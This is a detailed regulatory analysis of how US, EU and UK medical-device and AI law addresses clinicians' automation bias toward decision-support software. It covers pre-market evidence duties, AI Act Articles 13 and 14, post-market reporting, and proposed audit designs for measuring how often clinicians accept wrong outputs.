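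#### Human oversight and later monitoring

The FDA asks separately about agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks whether fewer opportunities for human review call for additional evaluation. Hall Render adds that the agency wants to know how human oversight should affect the standards a product must meet. One of the benchmark elements would check for human checkpoints before irreversible actions. A checkpoint ensures that someone has to click "approve", but to learn whether that person would stop a wrong action, the manufacturer would have to test reviewers with wrong actions.

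Another proposal would let the FDA accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that testing before sale captures only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant to make similar arrangements. The proposal would work for automation bias only if someone monitored clinicians. The three proposed monitoring methods are repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance. These could show that the software had become less accurate, but none is designed to show that its users had stopped checking it.

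The FDA is also considering a voluntary system that would let language model developers confidentially send it information about their models' limitations and known failures. This would help reviewers assess products built on another company's model. Hospitals and clinicians wouldn't see this information.

### Seeded-error tests

None of the US documents described above requires a seeded-error test, and none could, because guidance isn't binding and the discussion paper isn't guidance. The 2026 decision-support guidance doesn't recommend one, and the FDA's briefing on human-factors submissions didn't mention needing to show users wrong outputs. The FDA's reader-study guidance for image software advises against choosing cases by how the device performed on them, which weighs against such a test.

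A manufacturer can still justify such a test under the existing framework by listing the decision to accept or reject an output as a critical task. FDA reviewers can also ask for more evidence on a particular product. The FDA lists human-factors assessment as a measure against over-reliance. For the Sepsis ImmunoScore, that assessment would have been a natural place to examine how nurses and doctors respond to wrong scores.

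The law may discourage developers of non-device CDS from testing for automation bias. A developer stays outside regulation partly by maintaining that it doesn't intend clinicians to rely primarily on the software's recommendations. If it ran a seeded-error study and found that clinicians followed most of the wrong recommendations, it would create evidence against that claim.

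## What do EU and UK rules require before sale?

Unlike US and UK device legislation, EU legislation explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires manufacturers of high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing it to stay aware that they may over-rely on its output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that duty for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Until then, companies that sell decision support in the EU mainly follow the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which covers over-reliance only through general duties on safety, instructions and evidence.

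### Which software is a device in the EU

The MDR covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. It does not cover software that only stores, transmits or searches records. EU law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose recommendations a clinician can review independently. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that prescribing software is a medical device if it checks a patient's data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court was applying the directive that the MDR later replaced, but the MDR's definition is at least as broad. A drug-interaction checker that the FDA never reviews can therefore need a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

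Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent assessor called a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence before sale.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put a great deal of hospital software in class III, because many clinical decisions can kill. The official guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, also considers how much the output contributes to the decision. (Sobande (2025) describes the revised version that came out in June 2025.) It gives these indicative classes:

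| Patient's condition | Output diagnoses or treats | Output drives clinical management | Output only informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A manufacturer can get a sepsis alert into a lower risk class by describing it as information for the clinician instead of a prompt to act. Automation bias undermines that description, because if nurses start treatment after nearly every alert, the software is driving their decisions, whatever the stated intended purpose. A notified body can challenge the description, but the classification rule doesn't require the manufacturer to measure how often users follow the output.

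### The Medical Device Regulation

Annex I of the MDR sets an order for dealing with risks. The manufacturer must first reduce them as far as possible through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms where appropriate. Warnings and training come last, and the manufacturer must tell users about any risks that remain. A manufacturer therefore can't substitute a warning about automation bias for a design change that would have worked. For example, if a reliable confidence signal would stop clinicians from accepting many wrong outputs, a line in the manual about clinical judgement isn't enough.

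The annex also specifically requires manufacturers to address use error. They must reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a device's ergonomic features and the environment in which people will use it, and consider users' knowledge, experience, education and training.

The MDR does not mention automation bias, so it matters whether following wrong advice counts as a use error. The international usability standard defines use error as something the user does or fails to do that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. A clinician who accepts a false "normal" result seems to fit, if the manufacturer expected the clinician to catch it. But the standard excludes unexpected results caused by a malfunction, and a manufacturer could argue that the wrong output caused the harm.

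That argument would not help the manufacturer much. The MDR separately requires it to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a missed cancer is a risk in either case. The label mainly affects which of the company's teams investigates the problem. If the usability team treats wrong outputs as the algorithm team's responsibility, and the algorithm team measures only the model's accuracy, nobody tests the clinician and the software together.

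The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the expected clinical benefits, the device's performance, any special training users need, and any residual risks. The MDR doesn't specify how precisely manufacturers must describe a residual risk. "Users may over-rely on the output" and "accuracy fell from 62% to 40% when the output was wrong" both describe a residual risk, but a hospital can learn the size of the risk only from the second.

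Article 7 of the MDR also forbids manufacturers to mislead users in labels, instructions or advertising, including by failing to tell them about a likely risk of using the device as intended. In the earlier worked example, the brochure's claim of a 9.5-point gain in accuracy is true, but the same study found that clinicians made 22 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases where the software was wrong. A company that knew this and published only the gain would take a legal risk under Article 7, though it could reply that the gain already takes the 22 mistakes into account.

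The MDR also requires manufacturers to gather clinical evidence in a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date. The evidence must support the claimed benefit and show that the benefits outweigh the risks. How much it shows about automation bias depends on the claim. A company that claims its software detects 90% of fractures can rely on tests of the software alone, but one that claims doctors detect more fractures with the software needs data on doctors. In both cases, the company does not have to report doctors' results separately for cases where the software was wrong, although a notified body can ask for them when it reviews the balance of benefits and risks.

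Outsiders see little of this evidence. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so most decision-support software doesn't need one. A hospital that wants to know how clinicians performed with a class IIa product has to find the figure in the instructions or ask the manufacturer.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act will add to these duties for devices it classes as high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. This covers most AI decision support in class IIa and above. It excludes self-declared class I software and software that isn't AI, such as a drug-interaction checker that only applies rules written by pharmacists. Prescribers can over-rely on such checkers too, as Goddard's GPs did with simulated advice.

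Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with the Omnibus changes marked. Article 14 begins with a general requirement that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer, as provider, must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

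- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it is working;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act applies the awareness duty "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as clinical decision support does. All five duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

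Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics the provider used to measure it. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks to health, the oversight measures under Article 14, and any information deployers need to interpret the output. Article 13 does not require them to state the accuracy of the people using the system.

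The work divides as follows between the provider and the deployer, which is usually the hospital or practice:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Build | An interface that allows effective oversight, a way to override or stop the system, and automatic logs | Working arrangements that carry out the oversight measures the provider has identified |
| Test | Whether the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements, using measures and thresholds set in advance | No test before sale, but it must monitor the system in use |
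| State | Accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and oversight measures | For staff, that they will be subject to a high-risk system at work |
| People | Training for deployers, where appropriate | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

The division of duties between provider and hospital leaves a gap in protection against automation bias. The provider can assign a safeguard to the hospital, such as having radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's marks. The hospital must then follow the instructions, but the Act leaves it free to organise its own staff. If the instructions recommend an unaided first reading and the hospital has too few radiologists to do it, the safeguard won't be carried out. A provider that tested its product only with that safeguard in place would then have no evidence about the product as the hospital actually uses it.

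Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act's focus on providers and question whether the law should require only awareness of the risk instead of regulating it directly.

### A notice or evidence

The Act doesn't make clear whether the manufacturer in the worked example would satisfy the awareness duty by adding one sentence to its instructions: "Clinicians may over-rely on this software."

A manufacturer can reasonably argue that a general sentence about automation bias is enough, because the wording requires only awareness of a "possible tendency". It doesn't require clinicians to resist the tendency or limit how many wrong outputs they may accept. Article 13 lists in detail what the instructions must contain, and legislators could have included clinicians' results if they had wanted them disclosed.

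But the sentence looks inadequate beside the rest of the Act. The duty is to enable people to *remain* aware, and a clinician who read the manual months ago may not be thinking about it during a night shift. Awareness is also one of several means to Article 14's main requirement, that people can oversee the system effectively. Clinicians who know about automation bias and still accept most wrong outputs aren't overseeing the system effectively.

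Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale to ensure that they comply with the Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. The technical documentation must also include an assessment of the oversight measures needed. These rules strengthen the case for evidence, because a provider that wrote only a warning would struggle to explain what it had tested.

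The Act also defines foreseeable misuse to include use that results from predictable human behaviour. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to dismiss over-reliance as "abnormal use", because the Act describes over-reliance as a human tendency.

So the better reading is that a provider needs some evidence that its oversight measures work. The Act leaves the provider to choose what kind, however, and the options differ a great deal:

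| Evidence | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| A warning in the instructions | Clinicians could have read about the risk |
| A quiz after training | They understood it that day |
| A quiz some months later | They remained aware of it |
| A simulation with wrong outputs | They can reject bad advice |
| The same simulation, with an unaided comparison | How far the software itself causes their errors |

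A quiz some months later would fit the wording of the awareness duty most closely, but only the simulations would test whether oversight is effective. The earlier experiments on warnings and training showed that clinicians who know that software makes mistakes can still follow its wrong advice.

The duty to disclose is clearer when a manufacturer's own study shows that, on cases the software gets wrong, clinicians do worse with it than without it. That is a known circumstance that may lead to health risks, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe such circumstances, though the manufacturer could still argue about how much detail to give. This reading gives an advantage to a company that hasn't done the analysis, since it has no such result to report. Article 9 limits that advantage by requiring providers to identify foreseeable risks as well as known ones, and after decades of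 research nobody can plausibly call automation bias unforeseeable.

### How the two laws fit together

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* is the official guidance on applying the laws together. Two EU advisory groups, one on devices and one on AI, endorsed this set of questions and answers in June 2025. It isn't binding, and some of its dates are outdated because it predates the Omnibus.

The guidance recommends one set of technical documentation covering both laws. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the guidance also recommends user-centred design and discusses documenting the usability-engineering process. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, lists protection against automation bias, overseers' competence and their authority to override the system among the matters to cover under usability and training in its summary, *MDCG 2025-6*. "Protection" is a stronger word than "awareness",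 so notified bodies that apply it should expect more than a notice from manufacturers.

Placing automation bias under usability is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone tests users with wrong outputs. The clinical evaluation, which OpenRegulatory describes as central, may not cover this either if it reports only average accuracy. A manufacturer could complete both parts of the file properly without learning how its users respond to the software's errors.

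A harmonised standard could settle what evidence is enough. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to the state of research on automation bias. That would help more than a fixed list of measures, because the evidence on what works is still changing. A standard that required only a warning and an override button would be counterproductive, because manufacturers could meet it without testing their products with users.

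The European Union cited the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Omnibus calls for new standards that combine the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR, and requires the Commission to publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 13 and 14, and those would be the obvious place to explain what "enable to remain aware" means.

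### The timetable

High-risk duties for medical devices were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, with a final deadline a year later. Parliament and the Council rejected the moving date and turned the deadline into a fixed one. The main dates for devices are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty on AI literacy began |
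| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws are due |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission rules limiting duplicate duties are due |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13, 14 and the other high-risk duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, including older ones |

The literacy duty is the only one of these already in force, and the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of literacy, and the law states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A hospital might cover automation bias in training, but the duty doesn't specifically require it.

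Many products will be exempt from the 2028 duties for years. If a manufacturer lawfully puts at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This could discourage improvements. A company that redesigned its screen in 2029 to reduce over-reliance might have to bring the whole product into line with the AI Act, while a competitor that kept a worse screen would not. The 2030 deadline ends the exemption only for systems intended for public authorities, and it isn't clear which publicly funded hospitals count as public authorities.

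The rules due in August 2027 could also change what Article 14 requires of device makers. The Commission can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15, among others, where a product law already gives equal or better protection and overall protection doesn't fall. For automation bias, it would have to decide whether the MDR's duty on use error is equivalent to Article 14. That would be hard to defend, because the MDR never mentions over-reliance and manufacturers can dispute whether over-reliance counts as a use error. If the Commission accepted the equivalence anyway, the only explicit duty on automation bias would be removed for device makers before it applied to them.

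The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in December 2025, goes further. It would revise the MDR and change how the AI Act lists medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), device rules would become the primary framework. The Omnibus made this kind of change for machinery by moving it from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, but it left medical devices in Section A. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to products in Section B. For machinery, the Commission must write matching requirements into the sector's own rules by August 2028. If medical devices also moved to Section B, the Act's wording on automation bias would apply to them only if it were copied into the device rules.

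Taylor Wessing wrote before the Omnibus became law, when the MDR revision was still pending. A manufacturer planning a product for 2029 therefore knows that the AI Act currently classes the product as high-risk, but can't be sure that Article 14 will still apply to it directly.

### Current UK rules

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement the older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU MDR. The 2002 regulations set "essential requirements" similar to the MDR's. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, tell users about remaining risks and support the device's safety and performance with clinical data. The regulations don't mention automation bias, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain.

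The largest practical difference is classification. Great Britain has no equivalent of Rule 11, so a manufacturer can place much of its decision-support software in Class I and declare compliance itself. In the EU, a notified body would usually have to assess the same software. No outside assessor asks how users respond to wrong outputs before self-declared software is sold. Great Britain also accepts many CE-marked products, so a hospital may use some tools that an outside assessor has reviewed alongside others that only the manufacturer has reviewed.

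Reform in the UK has been slow. *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the government's reply to an earlier advisory body, traces the plan for new device regulations to a consultation response published in June 2022. In the meantime, the government relies partly on guidance from the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), to fill the gaps.

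### The National Commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body without legal powers. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

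The recommendation most relevant to automation bias is that the MHRA should guide manufacturers on human factors throughout the development, design and testing of software and AI devices. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient-safety risks in England, supports this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, "very much" welcomes the proposal and says the Commission's report recognises that human factors are integral to improving safety.

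Including testing could make the new guidance useful. The MHRA has published human-factors guidance for devices in general since 2017, so more advice to consider users would add little. If companies were asked to show users wrong outputs and compare the results with unaided decisions, the guidance would go beyond anything in the US documents or the text of the AI Act.

Healthcare professionals who responded to the Commission's call for evidence warned that a lack of AI-specific training increases the risk of automation bias, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning. HTN's trade-press article *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's research disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical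 evidence were insufficient. People who answer a call for evidence tend to have strong views, so these figures don't represent all clinicians or patients.

Several of the Commission's other recommendations could affect what manufacturers test and disclose. It wants a classification system that addresses the limits of self-declared Class I. It also wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out the risk controls each side has promised. If a manufacturer's safety case depends on clinicians judging a scan before they see the AI's output, the contract could include this requirement, so the hospital would know before signing that it had to provide the staff for it.

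The Commission also proposes staged authorisation, which it compares to L-plates for learner drivers. New AI would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. This could provide evidence of how clinicians respond to a product's real mistakes with real patients, which experiments usually lack. The supervised stage would have to record clinicians' decisions before they saw the output, at least for a sample of cases.

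Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology working group, wants manufacturers and regulators to be honest about AI's uncertainties so that clinicians can judge "when those outputs should be questioned". The Health Foundation, a research charity, held workshops with 78 members of the public and found that they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI in care. Their support depends on the assumption that clinicians will catch the software's mistakes, but regulators don't yet require manufacturers to test whether they do.

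*Healthcare Management*'s "'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare" quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against legal claims. She welcomes the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI errors, but regrets that the Commission makes no specific recommendation on product liability law.

HSSIB has begun investigating ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts notes. HTN reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. A doctor can over-rely on a fluent summary that leaves out a symptom just as easily as on a diagnosis, but guidance written for device manufacturers might never reach the company that made the summarising software.

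The government replied on 6 October 2026 with the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), which accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out initial next steps for each. This commits the government to a policy, but it doesn't change the 2002 regulations or place a new duty on any manufacturer. Until the MHRA publishes the human-factors guidance, a company selling in Great Britain has no AI-specific official advice on how to test whether clinicians will catch its software's mistakes.

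## What must be watched and reported after deployment?

The software's error rate and the share of its errors that clinicians accept can both change after sale. If the error rate rises from 2% to 4% and the share accepted rises from 40% to 60%, clinicians act on 24 errors per 1,000 cases instead of eight.

### Why the effect changes

Software can become less accurate as patients, equipment or clinical practice change, a problem engineers call drift. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration that produced more false positives over time. It also cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received version updates.

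A manufacturer can make some updates without new FDA review if it described them in a "predetermined change control plan" submitted with its original application (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025, *FDA Oversight*). The plan must cover how the manufacturer will test each change. A test of the model alone would not show whether clinicians rely on the new version more than the old one.

Clinicians may rely on the software more as they come to trust it or get busier, but reliance can also fall. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts repeated, and endoscopists responded less to polyp-detection prompts over a series of procedures. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a reliance rate it measured before sale will hold, or predict whether it will rise or fall.

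Hospitals may also start using a tool on patients, or giving it to staff, outside its stated purpose. If a manufacturer tested its software with radiologists reading adults' scans, and emergency doctors use it on children, nobody knows how often it is wrong for children or how often these doctors accept its errors.

### US duties

Manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. Hospitals must also report such events, but physicians' offices are exempt. The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) cover any event in which the device may have been a factor, including through user error. A serious injury is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or needs treatment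 to prevent permanent damage.

A manufacturer may have to report a case in which a clinician accepted its software's wrong advice. If the software labels an X-ray normal, the radiologist agrees, and the patient's cancer becomes life-threatening before anyone finds it, the software may well have contributed to the harm. The manufacturer can't avoid reporting the case just because the radiologist made the final decision.

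When nobody suffers serious harm, the manufacturer has to report only malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications, including the claims in its labelling, or to perform as intended. But a tool labelled as 98% accurate is expected to be wrong in 2% of cases, so a single wrong output doesn't show that it malfunctioned. The FDA may therefore never hear about errors that clinicians accepted but that did little harm, even though these could be early signs of worse ones.

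Manufacturers must also generally report a correction or removal within ten working days if they made it to reduce a risk to health. A correction can be a software change or new labelling. If a company redesigned its screen because clinicians were accepting dangerous errors, it would probably have to report the change, and the FDA might classify it as a recall.

Under section 522 of the device law, the FDA can order a post-market study of certain moderate-risk and high-risk devices, such as those whose failure would pose a serious risk. It could use such an order to make a manufacturer measure how often clinicians accept wrong outputs. It can also attach monitoring duties to a new type of device. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reports that when the FDA authorised sepsis-prediction software in April 2024, it required a plan for managing the software's performance after sale. Sandalow and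 colleagues note that such continuing duties are less common for devices cleared through 510(k), the route most AI devices have used.

None of these device duties applies to non-device CDS. If a clinician follows a wrong recommendation from such software and a patient dies, these rules do not require the developer to tell the FDA.

### EU duties

The MDR requires every manufacturer to run a post-market surveillance system that actively collects data on its device, and to use the data to update the risk assessment, instructions and clinical evaluation. For devices in class IIa and above, the manufacturer must also write periodic safety reports. The reports must estimate how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often, so that they can be used to calculate a rate of incidents and not just a count. For most decision-support software, the reports go to the notified body and not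 to the public.

Under the separate duty of vigilance, manufacturers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths. The harm can be indirect, so a delayed diagnosis can count. But the event must first be an "incident", which the MDR defines as a malfunction, a deterioration in performance, a use error due to the device's ergonomic features, an inadequacy in the manufacturer's information or an undesirable side-effect.

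A manufacturer could argue that a software error that a clinician accepted is none of these if the software performed within its stated accuracy and the screen was clear. That argument is weaker if the manufacturer knew that clinicians often accepted the software's errors but didn't tell them so, because the information it supplied may then have been inadequate. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, but they can detect a rise in accepted errors only if they count them.

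Article 72 of the AI Act gives the clearest legal basis for counting cases of automation bias. It requires providers of high-risk AI to collect data throughout a system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. A provider that monitored only the model's accuracy would struggle to show that people could still oversee the system effectively. Device makers can include this monitoring in their MDR surveillance system.

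Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, but for medical devices this covers only breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The MDR covers injuries. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so for devices they take effect with the other high-risk duties on 2 August 2028.

| Rule | Clinician accepts wrong advice and serious harm follows | Clinician accepts wrong advice without serious harm |
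|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Reportable if information reasonably suggests the device was a factor | Reportable only if the device malfunctioned and a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm |
| EU MDR | Probably reportable, but the manufacturer may dispute that it was an "incident" | Reportable if it was an "incident" that might have led to serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Not reportable unless it breached fundamental-rights law | Same |

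### Why accepted errors seldom surface

All these reporting duties depend on someone noticing that the software played a part. Suppose a radiologist reports a patient's chest X-ray as normal, and a different hospital finds lung cancer 18 months later. The record includes the radiologist's name and report. The first hospital may not have stored the software's output, or may since have installed a new version that flags the same image correctly. Staff will probably record a missed diagnosis and not report it to the manufacturer.

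Omission errors are the hardest to trace. According to *MDEF-AI*, software that fails to raise an alert logs no output, so the missed diagnosis appears in the record as the clinician's error. Staff who suspect a device may still not report it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists the usual reasons, including not recognising the link to the device, not knowing how to report and working in a culture where people don't report.

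Even a complete record can't show what the clinician would have done alone. In the earlier worked example, which covers cases where the software was wrong, clinicians got 60% of the cases wrong with the software and 38% of the same cases wrong without it. For every 60 accepted errors, about 38 would probably have happened anyway. An investigator can estimate that the software added the other 22, but can't identify which errors those were.

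### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 63% of them. Neither is the kind of decision support in which clinicians weigh a recommendation.

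The reports are also incomplete. None gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Manufacturers filed 91% of the events as malfunctions, but some of these were user errors, such as a patient using expired test strips. The database has no field for how the user and the AI interacted.

One case resembles the harm at issue here. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from software that assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake and filed the event as an injury. Babic and colleagues consider that label inaccurate because the software wasn't at fault. But the reporting rule covers user error, so the company's label seems correct.

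Their broader criticism is sound. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, nobody can tell from that case whether the software is faulty. A fault like this shows only across many patients, so a system built on individual reports won't reveal it. Automation bias is equally hard to see in a single case.

Other studies of the database support this. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and classified 108 as potentially related to AI, while another 148 had too little information to tell. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. Some of the other 94.8% may have caused harm that nobody reported.

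Recalls provide a little more evidence about users. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. The study combined US reports with the safety notices that manufacturers publish in Europe. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 had been recalled (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). The paper overstates this result when it says that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls", because the study matched problems and recalls by device and didn't establish why each recall happened. Usage problems also include any departure from what the manufacturer expected, not just over-reliance.

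### An audit in Kenya

Auditors can find cases where clinicians accepted wrong advice and nobody reported it. In 2024, clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics could click a button in their record system to get advice on the current patient from an assistant based on GPT-4o. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians compare the notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes for 1,469 of these consultations.

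The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations. Clinicians followed it fully in 25 and partly in 42, so they accepted at least some of it 58% of the time. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Reporting rules like those in the US would probably have missed all 67 cases.

Agweyu and colleagues contrast the 58% with the 22% of opportunities in which good advice reduced a risk already present in the notes, and suggest that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. The comparison isn't quite fair, because when the team rechecked the cases rated as major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "adopt" that advice without changing anything, but they had to revise their notes to benefit from good advice. The audit also had no consultations without AI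 for comparison. A later randomised trial in Kenya, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, followed 9,691 patients and found no significant difference in treatment failure.

### A workable monitoring scheme

A better audit would include an unaided comparison. For software that reads scans, it could work like this:

1. The hospital stores every output, the software version and the clinician's final decision.
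2. In a small random share of cases, the software hides its output until the clinician has recorded a decision, then shows it.
3. Auditors draw random samples of both kinds of case and establish the right answer later, from biopsies, follow-up or experts who can't see the output.
4. They count how often clinicians accepted the wrong outputs, and how often clinicians made the same mistakes while the output was hidden.

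Showing the output afterwards matters ethically, because the patient still gets the benefit of the software before anyone acts on the scan.

Only audited cases in which the output was wrong help measure automation bias. If 2% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 audited cases will include about 20 of these. If clinicians accept 12 of the 20, the acceptance rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either side requires about 92 wrong outputs, or 4,600 audited cases.

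A single hospital's audit may be too small to show whether seeing a wrong output makes clinicians more likely to err. Suppose a hospital audits 1,000 cases with the output shown and 1,000 with it hidden, and the output is wrong in 20 cases in each group. If clinicians make the same error in 12 of the 20 cases when they see the output and 8 of the 20 when they don't, that 20-point difference could easily be due to chance. Twenty hospitals that each audited 250 cases of each kind would together have about 100 wrong outputs per group, enough to measure a difference of that size to within about 14 points. Few hospitals could audit that many cases alone, so the manufacturer or a shared registry would have to pool the results.

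Auditors can also focus on cases where errors are likely. Suppose a model is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases, and a second, independent model disagrees with it in 500 cases, including 120 of the errors. Auditing those 500 would find 120 errors, compared with an expected ten in a random sample of the same size. Those errors may be unusually obvious, though, so auditors would still need a random sample of the remaining cases.

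Mistakes in the reference diagnosis are a bigger problem here than in most reader studies. If the software and the experts are each wrong on a random 2% of yes-or-no cases, about half of the apparent software errors will be the experts' mistakes. A second panel should recheck every apparent error, which is practical because there are only about 40 in 1,000 cases.

### Alternatives to auditing

Override rates are much easier to track, but even combined with the software's accuracy, they show only the minimum share of its errors that clinicians accept. Even researchers seldom collect these data. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found no study that reported how often clinicians agreed with or overrode the AI.

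A hospital could measure automation bias faster with planted test cases than by auditing ordinary ones. It could mix old scans with known diagnoses and wrong software outputs into radiologists' normal worklists. If 20 radiologists each got one a week for 50 weeks, the hospital would have 1,000 informative cases, as many as it would get from auditing 50,000 ordinary ones.

The ethical problem is that the hospital would deliberately give its staff wrong advice. Doing this with a current patient would be indefensible, because the clinician might act on the advice. Past scans avoid that danger, but reading them takes time away from real patients, and a fictitious patient in a live system could trigger real orders. The hospital would need to tell staff in advance that test cases will appear, reveal each one as soon as the radiologist has answered, and keep the results out of disciplinary files.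 It would also need to keep planted errors infrequent, because staff who suspect them can distort the results.

Periods without AI show whether clinicians can still work unaided, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin list planned downtime among their research priorities. If the software keeps running unseen, auditors can also check how clinicians do on the cases it gets wrong. But patients lose any benefit of the software during these periods. At the detection rates in the MASAI trial, screening 1,000 women without AI would find about 1.4 fewer cancers. Clinicians may also perform differently in these periods than they did before the software arrived, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. Briefly hiding the output in random cases avoids most of the loss to patients, so it's the better routine method, and occasional downtime can be used to check for lost skills.

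### Who holds the data

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that user behaviour can affect a system in practice, and asks how "clinical usage patterns and user interactions" influence performance over time. That invited evidence on automation bias, but the request doesn't name the problem or ask how often clinicians accept wrong outputs. It also states that it proposes no policy change.

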